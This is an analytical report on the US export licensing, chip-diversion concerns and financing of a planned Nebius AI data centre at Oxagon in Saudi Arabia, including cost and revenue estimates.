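The leading AI companies' biggest campuses have since grown to around 1 GW, 20 times the maximum at Oxagon. The planned West Virginia campus for Microsoft would be 27 times Oxagon's maximum, with deliveries starting in late 2027, at about the same time as Nebius's first phase. That project is also based on a preliminary document, a letter of intent, so even the largest customers use agreements of this kind.

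A leading lab would therefore be unlikely to train its main model at Oxagon, but it might rent the site to run finished models or smaller experiments. A company that trains specialised models for video, robotics or drug discovery could use all 15,000 GPUs for a single project, so Nebius would need only one or two such customers to fill the site.

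## US permission to send the chips to Saudi Arabia

The supplier needs a licence from the US Commerce Department to send Vera Rubin GPUs to Saudi Arabia, whoever buys them. The 50 MW could power about 15,000 of these GPUs. Humain has permission for a limited number of chips, but Nebius does not appear to have permission for Oxagon.

### The rule in December 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports, places Saudi Arabia in country group D:4, which covers countries where the United States is concerned about missile technology. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restored the licence requirement for advanced AI chips going to groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). US controls also cover chips made abroad with American technology, so servers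 shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan would still need a licence.

The licence requirement depends on where the chips are going, so it applies to Nebius even though the company is Dutch. An American neocloud would also need a licence for Oxagon. The new rule exempts US-headquartered companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, provided the exporter reports the shipments, but it does not exempt them in Saudi Arabia. Finland, France and Britain are outside all these country groups, so Nebius could send the same chips to its sites there if Saudi permission were late.

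The exporter applies for the licence. For Oxagon, that would usually be Nvidia or the company that builds the servers, with Nebius or Humain supplying details of the site and its users. If Nebius wanted to move chips it already had in Europe, it could apply itself.

Officials from the Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments can review an application. They consider how many chips are involved, who will own and operate them, what they are for, and whether they might reach someone else. The licence requirement for countries like Saudi Arabia goes back to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Under that version, reviewers were to presume approval unless the buyer or its parent was headquartered in an arms-embargoed country such as China. It is unclear whether the November rule also restored this presumption. Even with the presumption in place, officials slowed down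 large licences for the Gulf in 2024 while they reviewed the security risks.

US officials formally have 90 days to decide on an application, not counting time spent waiting for information. Humain's approval came six months after it and Nvidia announced their first plans in May 2025. That is a more realistic guide to how long a decision takes, although the date of the application is not public.

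The requirement needed restoring because of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and which would have set up a worldwide licensing system with different tiers of countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but BIS did not formally rescind it until November 2026. Until then, it was unclear whether many chips bound for Saudi Arabia needed a licence. BIS (2026) said in guidance dated 31 May that its non-enforcement policy also covered licence requirements based on destination, except for companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Read literally, the guidance could have let many chips into Saudi Arabia without a licence, yet the Commerce Department had approved Humain's purchases individually.

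The US-Saudi agreements on AI in May and November 2025 gave political support to these exports without removing the need for a licence.

### Humain's approval for 35,000 chips

On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised Humain and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the authorisation conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". KFGO, an American radio station's news site, put the value of 35,000 chips at about $1 billion. Humain's allowance is about 6% of the 600,000 GPUs it announced the same day.

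The Commerce Department has not published the conditions. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) supports the exports and recommends publishing the conditions. Publication would particularly help Nebius and its lenders, who need to know what a tenant at a Saudi data centre may do.

The approval limits total computing power, according to Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025), so a faster chip uses up more of it. The Commerce Department has not explained the conversion, but BIS normally compares chips by total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. With Nvidia's published speeds for 4-bit numbers, the calculation is:

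GB300: 15,000 × 4 = 60,000 TPP

Rubin: 35,000 × 4 = 140,000 TPP

15,000 Rubin GPUs × 140,000 ÷ 60,000 = 35,000 GB300 equivalents

A full 50 MW for Nebius would therefore use Humain's entire approval. At the higher speed Nvidia also quotes for Rubin, the total would be 50,000.

Humain's own plans already exceed the limit. By the same method, the 21,000 Rubin GPUs in the 84 MW expansion count as 49,000 GB300s. The other 6,000 or so GPUs are Blackwell Ultra, the same generation as the GB300, and count roughly one for one, for a total of about 55,000. Humain does not seem to have announced any later approval, so it probably needs one even without the Nebius deal, unless its unnamed US customer gets its own licence.

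### Whether Nebius needs its own licence

A US export licence normally covers only the transaction described in the application, including its buyer, users and purpose. The permission Nebius needs therefore depends on who buys the chips, which the companies have not disclosed.

| Arrangement at Oxagon | Does Humain's approval cover it? | What would be needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nebius buys and operates the chips | Almost certainly not | A new licence that names Nebius |
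| Humain buys and operates them, and Nebius rents the machines | Possibly, if the conditions allow it | A larger approval for anything near 50 MW |
| Humain imports them and hands them over to Nebius | Probably not, because BIS also controls transfers within a country | A licence for the transfer |

The first arrangement is the most likely, given the evidence that Nebius is leasing space for its own equipment. Microsoft's experience in the UAE suggests that the operator needs its own licence. Microsoft disclosed in November 2025 that it had obtained licences to ship chips to its data centres there, and G42 received separate approval later that month.

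It is harder to tell whether US permission covers the second arrangement. The Commerce Department's statement concerns chips that Humain buys and does not address whether a foreign cloud company may rent them and resell the computing power. Humain presumably knows from the conditions of its approval, but no public document settles the question.

Nebius should be a fairly acceptable applicant. It has American data centres and works for Meta and Microsoft. Its sale of its Russian division in 2024 also matters, because the rules are much stricter for countries in group D:5, which includes Russia, and also cover subsidiaries. DataVolt's promise to use no Chinese components may help too. The main difficulty is that Nebius has many customers, so officials would want to know how it checks their identities.

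Another possible route is the Data Center Validated End User (VEU) scheme, which BIS created in 2024 to let trusted data centre operators receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Applicants had to describe their security and customers and accept inspections. Qualifying would be a lot of work for a single 50 MW site, and it is unclear how much of the scheme survived the later rule changes.

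For the chips to leave the factory by the start of November 2027, the supplier would have to apply by early August if officials kept to 90 days, or by May if they took six months. The supplier would find it hard to complete an application before Nebius and Humain agreed who would own and run the machines. If they signed their contract in July 2027 and the review took six months from then, permission would arrive in January 2028, after the promised quarter.

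Nebius can avoid this delay by having its supplier apply before the contract is final. Licences usually last four years, so an early one would probably not expire before the later phases opened. An application in the first half of 2027 would also show that Nebius was serious about the site.

### Renting computing power to Chinese companies

Until November 2026, the United States controlled shipments of chips but mostly did not control their use over the internet. BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power remotely was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent one in another country.

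The new rule restricts this. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips will go into a data centre that supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or to their subsidiaries. Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS will decide these applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop. (The official text writes "SI", for super intelligence, where most people would write AI, because of a presidential order.)

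The threshold is 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster. In Rubin GPUs, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 140,000 = about 86 GPUs

Eighty-six GPUs would fill little more than one 72-GPU rack, and a full 50 MW would hold 208 such racks. At 3.3 kW per GPU, the 86 GPUs need less than 0.3 MW. Nebius's recent contracts bring in about $25 million a year per megawatt, so a single Chinese customer paying around $7 million a year could take a site over the limit.

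The limit can also apply to several sites together. BIS counts data centres as linked if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them as a unified whole. A neocloud may want to link its sites this way so that customers can move between them. If Nebius linked Oxagon to its Finnish data centre, Chinese customers' use of the Finnish site would count towards the same 12 million TPP. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves such customers.

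A neocloud with customers worldwide therefore has to do several things that an ordinary cloud company might have skipped:

- Find out where each large customer's ultimate parent is based. A company registered in Singapore may belong to a Chinese group.
- Ask resellers who their customers are, because the rule covers indirect access.
- Add up how much computing power restricted customers use, across linked sites.
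- Refuse or limit those customers, or get a licence before they exceed the threshold.

If a data centre starts supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies after the chips arrive, its owner, its operator or whoever makes the transfer must get a licence. At Oxagon this could involve both Nebius and its landlord, so their contract should specify who checks the customers and who pays if the checks fail.

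Operators that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Nebius has not disclosed whether this affects any of its sites. Morrison Foerster also notes that BIS made "contestable" assertions about whether some earlier arrangements were legal, so past Chinese business could complicate a new application.

For Oxagon, the new rule mostly adds a condition, because chips going to Saudi Arabia already needed a licence. The simplest way for Nebius to meet that condition would be to fill the site with one or two large American or European customers.

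A violation at another Saudi data centre might also affect Nebius by delaying chips for Oxagon, since BIS warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face new licence requirements or a lower export status. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and could still change the threshold or the treatment of linked sites.

### The defence bill

Congress was also preparing to add chip controls to the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding three export-control bills, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). He was the last lawmaker whose consent was needed.

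The AI Overwatch Act, the most important of the three measures under discussion in July 2026, would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where exported chips are, and the Match Act concerns chipmaking equipment.

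The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is dated 8 December. The next day, the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported in *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026) that the text would tighten limits on chip exports to China. Both chambers still had to pass the bill, and the president had to sign it.

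These measures are aimed at China, and Saudi Arabia is not usually among the "countries of concern" in such laws. Among them, location checks would probably affect Oxagon most. They would add some work for Nvidia and Nebius, but they could make a Saudi licence easier to approve because officials could confirm that the chips had stayed in the country.

### The dispute over chips for the Gulf

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and a prominent defender of selling chips to the Gulf, argued in 2025 that if the United States refused, Gulf states would buy from China and Chinese technology would become the standard there. The Middle East Institute argues that the United States needs more computing capacity than it can build at home and should expand through partners overseas. When the Commerce Department approved the sales to Humain and G42, it said they would promote American leadership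 in AI.

The threat to buy Chinese chips was weaker than it sounded. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year and would sell most of them in China. But Huawei has had a cloud region in Riyadh since 2023, and Saudi Arabia could expand that relationship as Chinese production grows. Critics can also cite the cloud region to argue that American chips in the kingdom would be too close to Chinese companies.

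Opponents fear that someone would divert chips to China. US officials recently investigated whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based chip firm, had helped Chinese companies evade export controls. Arab News' *US to blacklist Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal, source says* (2026) reports that the United States was about to put the firm on its trade blacklist. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, but Arab News' *Nvidia chief admits chip smuggling to China* (2026) reports that he has since acknowledged diversion in testimony to Congress.

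Sacks replied that modern AI systems are racks that are eight feet tall and weigh two tons, so an inspector can visit the data centre and count them. His argument is convincing for Oxagon, where 208 racks would stand in a few halls run by a listed company. Diversion is easier before chips reach their destination or when several traders handle them. If Nvidia's supplier shipped complete racks straight to the site, the risk of diversion would be small.

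**Remote use.** Counting racks does not show who is using them. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives to train AI models on rented Nvidia servers. Chinese companies may also have used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips. According to Quartz (2026), the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule opened a possible route through countries such as Malaysia, and BIS tried to close that route with its May 2026 guidance.

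The November rule is the government's main response. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed it as "an important step" in a statement titled *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). A week later, in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (2026), Derek Scissors and Audrye Wong of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, still accused Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes that China exploits.

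The rule will be hard to enforce because it depends on what companies know about their customers. A Chinese firm can rent through a shell company, and a neocloud with unsold capacity has little reason to check closely who its customers are. This is the strongest objection to the Nebius plan because Nebius's whole business is selling remote access. Limiting the site to two named customers, rather than opening it to anyone with a credit card, would largely answer the objection.

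**Theft of model weights.** Someone who copied the weights of a leading model could run it without paying to train it. In a 2024 report, the research organisation RAND identified 38 ways to attack model weights, including bribing staff and gaining physical access to the machines. Security requirements and encryption reduce the danger, but outsiders can't judge how well Humain's conditions address it while those conditions remain secret. The US government also lost one tool for protecting model weights when the November rule removed the export classification that the AI Diffusion Rule had created for them.

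No theft of model weights from a Gulf data centre is publicly known. At Oxagon, the weights at risk would mainly be those of finished models that customers run there, since a leading lab is unlikely to train its main model at the site. Such a lab might keep its best model out of Saudi Arabia and use the site for less valuable ones, even if the licence didn't require it.

The last objection is that the United States could lose control over the chips once they were installed. A future Saudi government might seize them or demand priority for its own projects. Supporters can reply that Gulf buyers would still depend on Nvidia for software, spare parts and the next generation of chips, and that Washington can refuse later licences. This leverage works, but slowly, because installed chips remain useful for years. The concern is more serious for a campus of several gigawatts than for 50 MW.

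For a project of this size, these arguments are more likely to affect the conditions of a licence than to prevent one. The administration has already approved more computing power for Humain than Nebius's first phases would need. Politics could still cause delay. Morrison Foerster describes predictions of intense congressional oversight of chip diversion, and officials may be more cautious if a new smuggling case is in the news when the Oxagon application arrives.

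### What would show whether permission is on course

The US Commerce Department keeps individual licence applications confidential, so outsiders may learn of one only if a company discloses it. A lack of news in early 2027 would therefore be weak evidence that no company had applied, but several events would be more informative.

| Period | On course | In trouble |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2027 | Humain announces an approval beyond 35,000 chips, or Saudi Arabia gets an export status like the UAE's | BIS tightens the rules for Saudi Arabia or investigates a data centre there |
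| June to August 2027 | Vera Rubin systems for Humain's US customer and its own cloud arrive in the kingdom | Humain postpones them because it has no licence |
| When Nebius signs a contract | Nebius says that it or its supplier already has permission | The contract depends on a licence that nobody has applied for |
| Fourth quarter of 2027 | Racks arrive at Oxagon | A hall is ready but empty, and Nebius sends its chips elsewhere |

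If the US customer's chips are going to Saudi Arabia, their delivery would be the most useful test of whether Nebius could get permission too. Approval for an American user would not guarantee approval for a Dutch cloud company with customers worldwide, but a refusal would be a very bad sign for Nebius.

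## Who pays for the building, the grid and the chips

Getting Nebius's 50 MW running at Oxagon would cost roughly $2–2.5 billion. Most of that would be for chips, which Nebius would probably buy. DataVolt and Humain would pay for the building. The companies have not said who would pay for the grid connection, but it should be by far the smallest of the three costs.

| Bill | Likely payer | Rough cost for 50 MW | Outside money announced |
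|---|---|---|---|
| Building, including cooling and internal power supply | DataVolt and Humain | $500 million | None for this site |
| Grid connection | Humain, DataVolt or Neom | $20 million or more | A loan to Humain for grid works, with no known link to Oxagon |
| Chips, servers and network | Nebius | $1.5–2 billion | None for this site |

DataVolt and Humain must already be spending some of their own money, since work has begun.

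### What the building costs

Martin put the cost of DataVolt's data centre at $1 billion. This almost certainly means the first 100 MW, which is the facility that Rajit Nanda promised to finish in 13 months. Spread over the whole 360 MW phase, $1 billion would be only $2.8 million per megawatt, far too little for a modern data centre. The cost is therefore:

$1 billion ÷ 100 MW = $10 million per megawatt

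For comparison, Nexithon Technologies puts the value of Humain's contract with Al Moammar Information Systems (MIS) at more than SAR 8.77 billion ($2.3 billion). MIS did not publish a price. It told the stock exchange only that the contract was worth more than 689% of its 2025 revenue of SAR 1.3 billion, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Humain Expands Saudi AI Data Centre Project to 250MW With MIS Deal*. The SAR 8.77 billion is probably a minimum calculated from that percentage and an unrounded revenue figure.

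The contract grew from 50 MW to 250 MW, and the sum could cover all of it or only the 200 MW that Humain added. The second reading is more likely. The original 50 MW is continuing on its earlier schedule, and Nexithon Technologies lists a separate $52.7 million design and supervision contract for the 200 MW expansion alone. MIS described the new work as engineering, procurement and construction, which normally means a finished building with power and cooling but no GPUs. On that reading:

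SAR 8.77 billion ÷ 200 MW = SAR 43.9 million, or $11.7 million per megawatt

If the sum covers all 250 MW, the figure drops to $9.4 million. Both are minimums.

The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal estimates in *Financing KSA's Data Center Build Out* (2026) that adding about 620 MW of capacity across Saudi Arabia by 2030 will cost $7–9 billion.

| Project or estimate | Cost per megawatt |
|---|---|
| DataVolt and Humain at Oxagon | $10 million |
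| MIS for Humain, 200 MW | At least $11.7 million |
| Mega Or's data centres for Nebius in Israel | $11 million |
| Alvarez & Marsal's estimate for Saudi Arabia | $11–15 million |

DataVolt's figure is the lowest, although a remote site with corrosive soil and no Chinese equipment ought to cost more than average. The $1 billion may be rounded, or it may exclude items such as the backup turbines. At $12–14 million per megawatt, the first 100 MW would cost $1.2–1.4 billion, and DataVolt and Humain would have to fund the difference or charge a higher rent.

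Investors would probably still be interested at the lower price. According to BCG's *AI Data Centers ME*, they look for Middle Eastern sites where the "core and shell" (the structure before its final fit-out) costs less than $10 million per megawatt and the first capacity is available within 12 to 24 months.

Alvarez & Marsal assumes that lenders provide 50–75% of the cost of a Saudi data centre. At Oxagon, lenders would provide $500–750 million and the owners $250–500 million. Saudi banks could easily lend this much, since their loans to the private sector total SAR 3.4 trillion, or about $900 billion. They would find it harder if many projects sought loans at once. If half of Saudi Arabia's announced data-centre capacity opened by 2030, Alvarez & Marsal estimates that developers would need to borrow $14–32 billion, and a larger group of lenders would have to share the risk.

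Nanda said in September that a loan for Oxagon was close, but DataVolt does not appear to have announced one since, so the loan is still the main gap in the building's funding.

### Humain's cash and the claims on it

Humain can afford its part. On 1 November 2026 Saudi Aramco completed its purchase of 49% of Humain, leaving PIF with 51%. *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026) reproduces a joint statement in which the two shareholders put Aramco's cash contributions to Humain in 2026 at about SAR 9.9 billion ($2.6 billion). Aramco is also transferring AI, computing and digital assets. Because the cash goes to Humain and not to PIF, Humain can spend it on construction.

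If Humain and DataVolt shared the owners' part of the building equally, Humain would pay $125–250 million, or 5–10% of Aramco's cash.

Other projects will compete for the money, however. The MIS contract alone would use almost 90% of it if Humain borrowed nothing. The November statement also gives Humain a target of 3 GW by 2030, well above the 1.9 GW that Hancock reported. *KSA's National Service Catalogue for AI Data Centers* (2026), from the Saudi communications ministry, estimates that the country will need $130 billion of capital spending by 2030 for the same 3 GW. That is $43 million per megawatt, so the estimate must include the chips. Aramco's contribution would cover 2% of the $130 billion.

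Supplying Nebius with $1.5–2 billion of computers would use more than half of Aramco's cash on one customer at one site, so Humain has a strong reason to look for tenants who bring their own chips. This is further evidence that Nebius would buy the computers itself.

Aramco also plans to use Humain's infrastructure for its own industrial AI. If Nebius withdrew, Humain might use some of the space at Oxagon for Aramco's work or its own cloud. The building is therefore more likely to be finished than to be occupied by Nebius.

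### The loans for grid connections and GPUs

The two loans Humain signed in November, worth up to SAR 2.5 billion ($667 million), come from Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund (Infra). Arab News reports that they are the first under Infra's AI Data Center Financing Program and follow the non-binding framework the two organisations announced in January. They amount to 56% of the framework's total. Neither side has disclosed the interest rate, the length of the loans or how much Humain has drawn.

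**Grid.** The larger loan, up to SAR 1.4 billion ($373 million), pays for grid works for up to 1 GW of future IT capacity, according to Nexithon Technologies. That works out at:

$373 million ÷ 1,000 MW = about $0.37 million per megawatt

At this rate, connecting the first 100 MW at Oxagon would cost $37 million. The actual cost could be much higher, because the loan may not cover all of it and a small project cannot spread the cost of a substation over as many megawatts. But even at three times that figure, the connection would cost only about a tenth as much as the building. The grid connection is much more likely to delay Oxagon than to make it unaffordable.

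The other loan, up to SAR 1.1 billion ($293 million), is for GPUs and their deployment, enough for about 25 MW of IT load. It comes to $11.7 million per megawatt, well below the cost of complete AI systems. If Humain used HGX B300 servers, 25 MW would support about 10,700 GPUs, and the loan would provide $27,000 for each. That is close to the $29,000 per chip implied by KFGO's valuation of Humain's US export approval. The loan might therefore cover the GPUs, while Humain paid for most of the servers, network and storage around them.

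Nothing public shows that either loan will pay for work at Oxagon. The January framework was for up to 250 MW, the same size as the MIS contract, so Infra's money may be meant for the MIS sites, though the match could be a coincidence.

### Why lenders want an anchor customer

A lender to a data centre expects to be repaid from the rent. If the borrower cannot pay, the lender can take over the building, but an empty data centre in a new industrial city would be hard to sell. Asthana (2026), in *Data centre lenders tighten scrutiny as Asia's power constraints bite*, lists the quality of tenants' commitments among the decisive factors in such financing, along with electricity and readiness to build.

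Suppose DataVolt and Humain borrowed $600 million for the first 100 MW at 7% interest and repaid it in equal instalments over 10 years. They would owe about $85 million a year. If tenants paid an assumed rent of $2 million per megawatt a year, the outcome would depend on how much Nebius took:

- With 50 MW, Nebius would pay $100 million a year, enough to cover the loan and some of the running costs even if the other half stayed empty.
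- With 20 MW, it would pay $40 million, less than half of what the owners owed.

If Nebius signed a seven-year contract, the owners would still owe about $224 million when Nebius was free to leave. A lender might therefore ask for a longer contract, a smaller loan or a guarantee from the shareholders.

Signed customers can help a company borrow for chips. In one American example, the neocloud Lambda borrowed $1 billion for GPU servers on 1 October 2026 at a fixed 6.78% (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *How Contracts Turn GPUs Into Investment-Grade Debt*). Lambda already had contracts to supply the servers to two investment-grade customers, and Moody's rated the loan Baa1, which is also investment grade, meaning that the debt is likely to be repaid. Lambda can take the money in stages, an arrangement called a "delayed draw" loan, which would suit a site like Oxagon that opens in phases.

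Infra reportedly finalises a loan only if customers have contracted at least half of the project's capacity or are in advanced negotiations for it. Nebius's 50 MW is exactly half of the first 100 MW, and DataVolt had described its talks with Nebius as advanced. If the project applied to Infra, the preliminary agreement might meet this requirement, and the publicity in October would have had a practical purpose.

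This explanation depends on a rule reported only by Nexithon Technologies, which describes it as one of Infra's published criteria, so the rule should be treated as unconfirmed. No public evidence shows that Oxagon has applied to the programme or received money from it. Even without the rule, half of the capacity is a natural share for a first large tenant.

The project seems to fit Infra's other reported criteria, which include at least 10 MW of IT load, access to subsea cables, a PUE of about 1.4 or better, and a design that lets engineers maintain any part without shutting down the computers. Infra also wants the site to be in a designated AI data centre hub, but it is unclear whether Oxagon is one.

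If Infra did apply the rule, Nebius would have little room to reduce its share. If Nebius took only 40 MW, DataVolt and Humain would need another customer for the other 10 MW before they could complete the loan. Nexithon Technologies overstates the Nebius agreement by calling it a "signed offtake", since it is a preliminary framework.

### How Nebius would pay for the chips

Nebius is growing very quickly and spending far more than it earns. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was $980.8 million, according to ServerNews, and it spent $7.3 billion on equipment and other long-term assets. Its forecasts also put spending far above revenue.

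| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Near the bottom of a $3.0–3.4 billion range | $12–13 billion |
| Capital spending | About $27 billion | $40–45 billion |
| Customer prepayments | $10 billion | $17–20 billion |

The existing business is roughly breaking even. Nebius made an operating profit of $50.4 million in the quarter, but $112.5 million of interest and a one-off $49.5 million charge for converting bonds into shares turned this into a net loss of $37.5 million. The company expects to break even before tax in the fourth quarter of 2027.

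Nebius's shares nevertheless fell sharply when it published these results on 12 November. 金融界's *股价跳水！Nebius(NBIS.US)全年营收指引不及预期、明年资本开支指引超400亿美元，难缓AI支出融资担忧* (2026) attributed the fall to the disappointing revenue forecast and worries about how Nebius would finance its spending. Quarterly revenue had beaten expectations by 8%. The shares had also more than doubled in roughly the first half of the year, as Constantin (2026) noted in July in *Reflection signs a $1bn AI compute deal with Nebius*. A lower share price makes it more expensive for Nebius to raise money by selling new shares or bonds that convert into them.

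Nebius plans $40–45 billion of capital spending in 2027 and expects to cover 75–85% of it with customer prepayments and borrowing secured on contracts with investment-grade customers, according to 东方财富网's *Nebius第三季度客户预付款覆盖相关资本开支逾100% 2027年资本开支计划达400亿至450亿美元* (2026). The remaining $6–11 billion must come from Nebius's own cash, ordinary borrowing or new shares.

Prepayments on contracts Nebius signed in the third quarter covered more than 100% of the related capital spending, up from 50–60% in the second. On such terms, a customer pays for the chips before Nebius has to. If Nebius found such a customer for Oxagon, it would need very little of its own money for the site, but the customer would probably want money back if the hall opened late.

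Those terms depend on a few very large customers. S&P Global counted more than $45 billion of long-term contracts in June, and the Meta agreement alone could account for $27 billion of that. A smaller customer, the young American AI startup Reflection, agreed in July to spend more than $1 billion with Nebius through 2029. A contract of that size could fill a large part of Oxagon, but a lender would probably consider Reflection a riskier customer than Meta.

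Chips for the full 50 MW at Oxagon would cost 3–5% of Nebius's planned spending for 2027, and chips for a first phase of 10 MW would cost about 1%. Nebius should therefore be able to fund the site if it has a customer there. Without a customer, Oxagon would be easy to cut, because the chips would have to come out of the $6–11 billion that prepayments and secured loans do not cover.

### What 50 MW could earn

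**The cost of the chips.** Nebius's own figures give a rough price. It plans to add more than 1 GW in 2027 for its $40–45 billion, or about $40 million per megawatt. Its recent contracts, at $25 million a year per megawatt, point to the same price, because ServerNews reported that comparable contracts paid back their cost in 19 months of revenue:

$25 million × 19 ÷ 12 = about $40 million per megawatt

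Some of this pays for buildings that Nebius owns. At Oxagon it would probably rent the building, so Nebius's cost should be $30–40 million per megawatt, or $1.5–2 billion for 50 MW. The example below uses $2 billion to be cautious. With about 15,000 GPUs in 50 MW, that is about $133,000 for each GPU and its share of the servers, network and storage.

At $25 million of revenue per megawatt, the site would bring in $1.25 billion a year, equivalent to renting out each GPU around the clock for about $9.50 an hour.

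Running the site might cost $200 million a year. That estimate allows $100 million for rent, $29 million for electricity, $20 million for war-risk insurance, and the rest for staff, repairs and network connections. If Nebius borrowed the whole $2 billion at 7% and repaid it over five years, it would also pay about $440 million in interest in total.

The table covers the chips' first five years after purchase, the period over which Nebius depreciates them in its accounts. The figures are in millions of dollars.

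| Case | Revenue | Running costs | Chips | Interest | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens on time at today's price | 6,250 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 440 | 2,810 |
| Prices a third lower throughout | 4,170 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 440 | 730 |
| Opens a year late, with the chips idle | 5,000 | 800 | 2,000 | 440 | 1,760 |
| A year late and a third cheaper | 3,330 | 800 | 2,000 | 440 | 90 |

If prices fell by a third, Nebius would lose about three-quarters of its surplus, because its costs would stay the same. A year's delay would remove more than a third of the surplus. Nebius would still have a surplus after either one, but both together would leave it with almost nothing after five years. If the site opened on time, Nebius would break even at a price of about $14 million per megawatt, 45% below today's.

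The first case is probably too optimistic. The $25 million comes from contracts that Nebius signed during a shortage, and the payback figure is for contracts of only one to three years. After that, Nebius would have to rent out ageing chips in competition with newer ones. If it earned the full price for three years and half that for the next two, the surplus would be about $1.6 billion. The example also leaves out tax, software development and any time the machines are unrented.

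Nebius can do more about a delay than about prices. It could send idle chips to another site, or hold off ordering chips until DataVolt had nearly finished the hall. Either step would avoid most of the loss in the third row. A long fixed-price contract would protect it from falling prices, as long as the customer kept paying.

### The risk of lending to neoclouds

Investors have become more cautious about neoclouds, which borrow heavily to buy chips that lose value quickly. The Australian neocloud Firmus dropped its plan to list on the stock market in October 2026 after struggling to attract global investors. It had hoped to raise as much as $5.5 billion (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia has put $170bn on the line for neoclouds*). The investment chief of a large Australian pension fund said that the company's story was compelling but its valuation was not.

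Nvidia's Jensen Huang called demand for neoclouds "off the charts" in the same month. Nvidia has a large financial interest in their success. It has made up to $164.5 billion of guarantees and other commitments to support new data centres, and has invested, or agreed to invest, more than $7 billion directly in AI cloud providers. Some of the guarantees require Nvidia to pay landlords if their tenants default.

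Such a guarantee would make the Oxagon building much easier to finance, since a lender could rely on Nvidia as well as Nebius. Nvidia has not announced one for the site. Without it, DataVolt and Humain risk a general fall in computing prices that would weaken Nebius and most of its possible replacements at once. Their lenders would then have to seek repayment from Humain's shareholders, whose combined wealth is far greater than the cost of the building. It is unclear whether PIF or Aramco would guarantee the debt.
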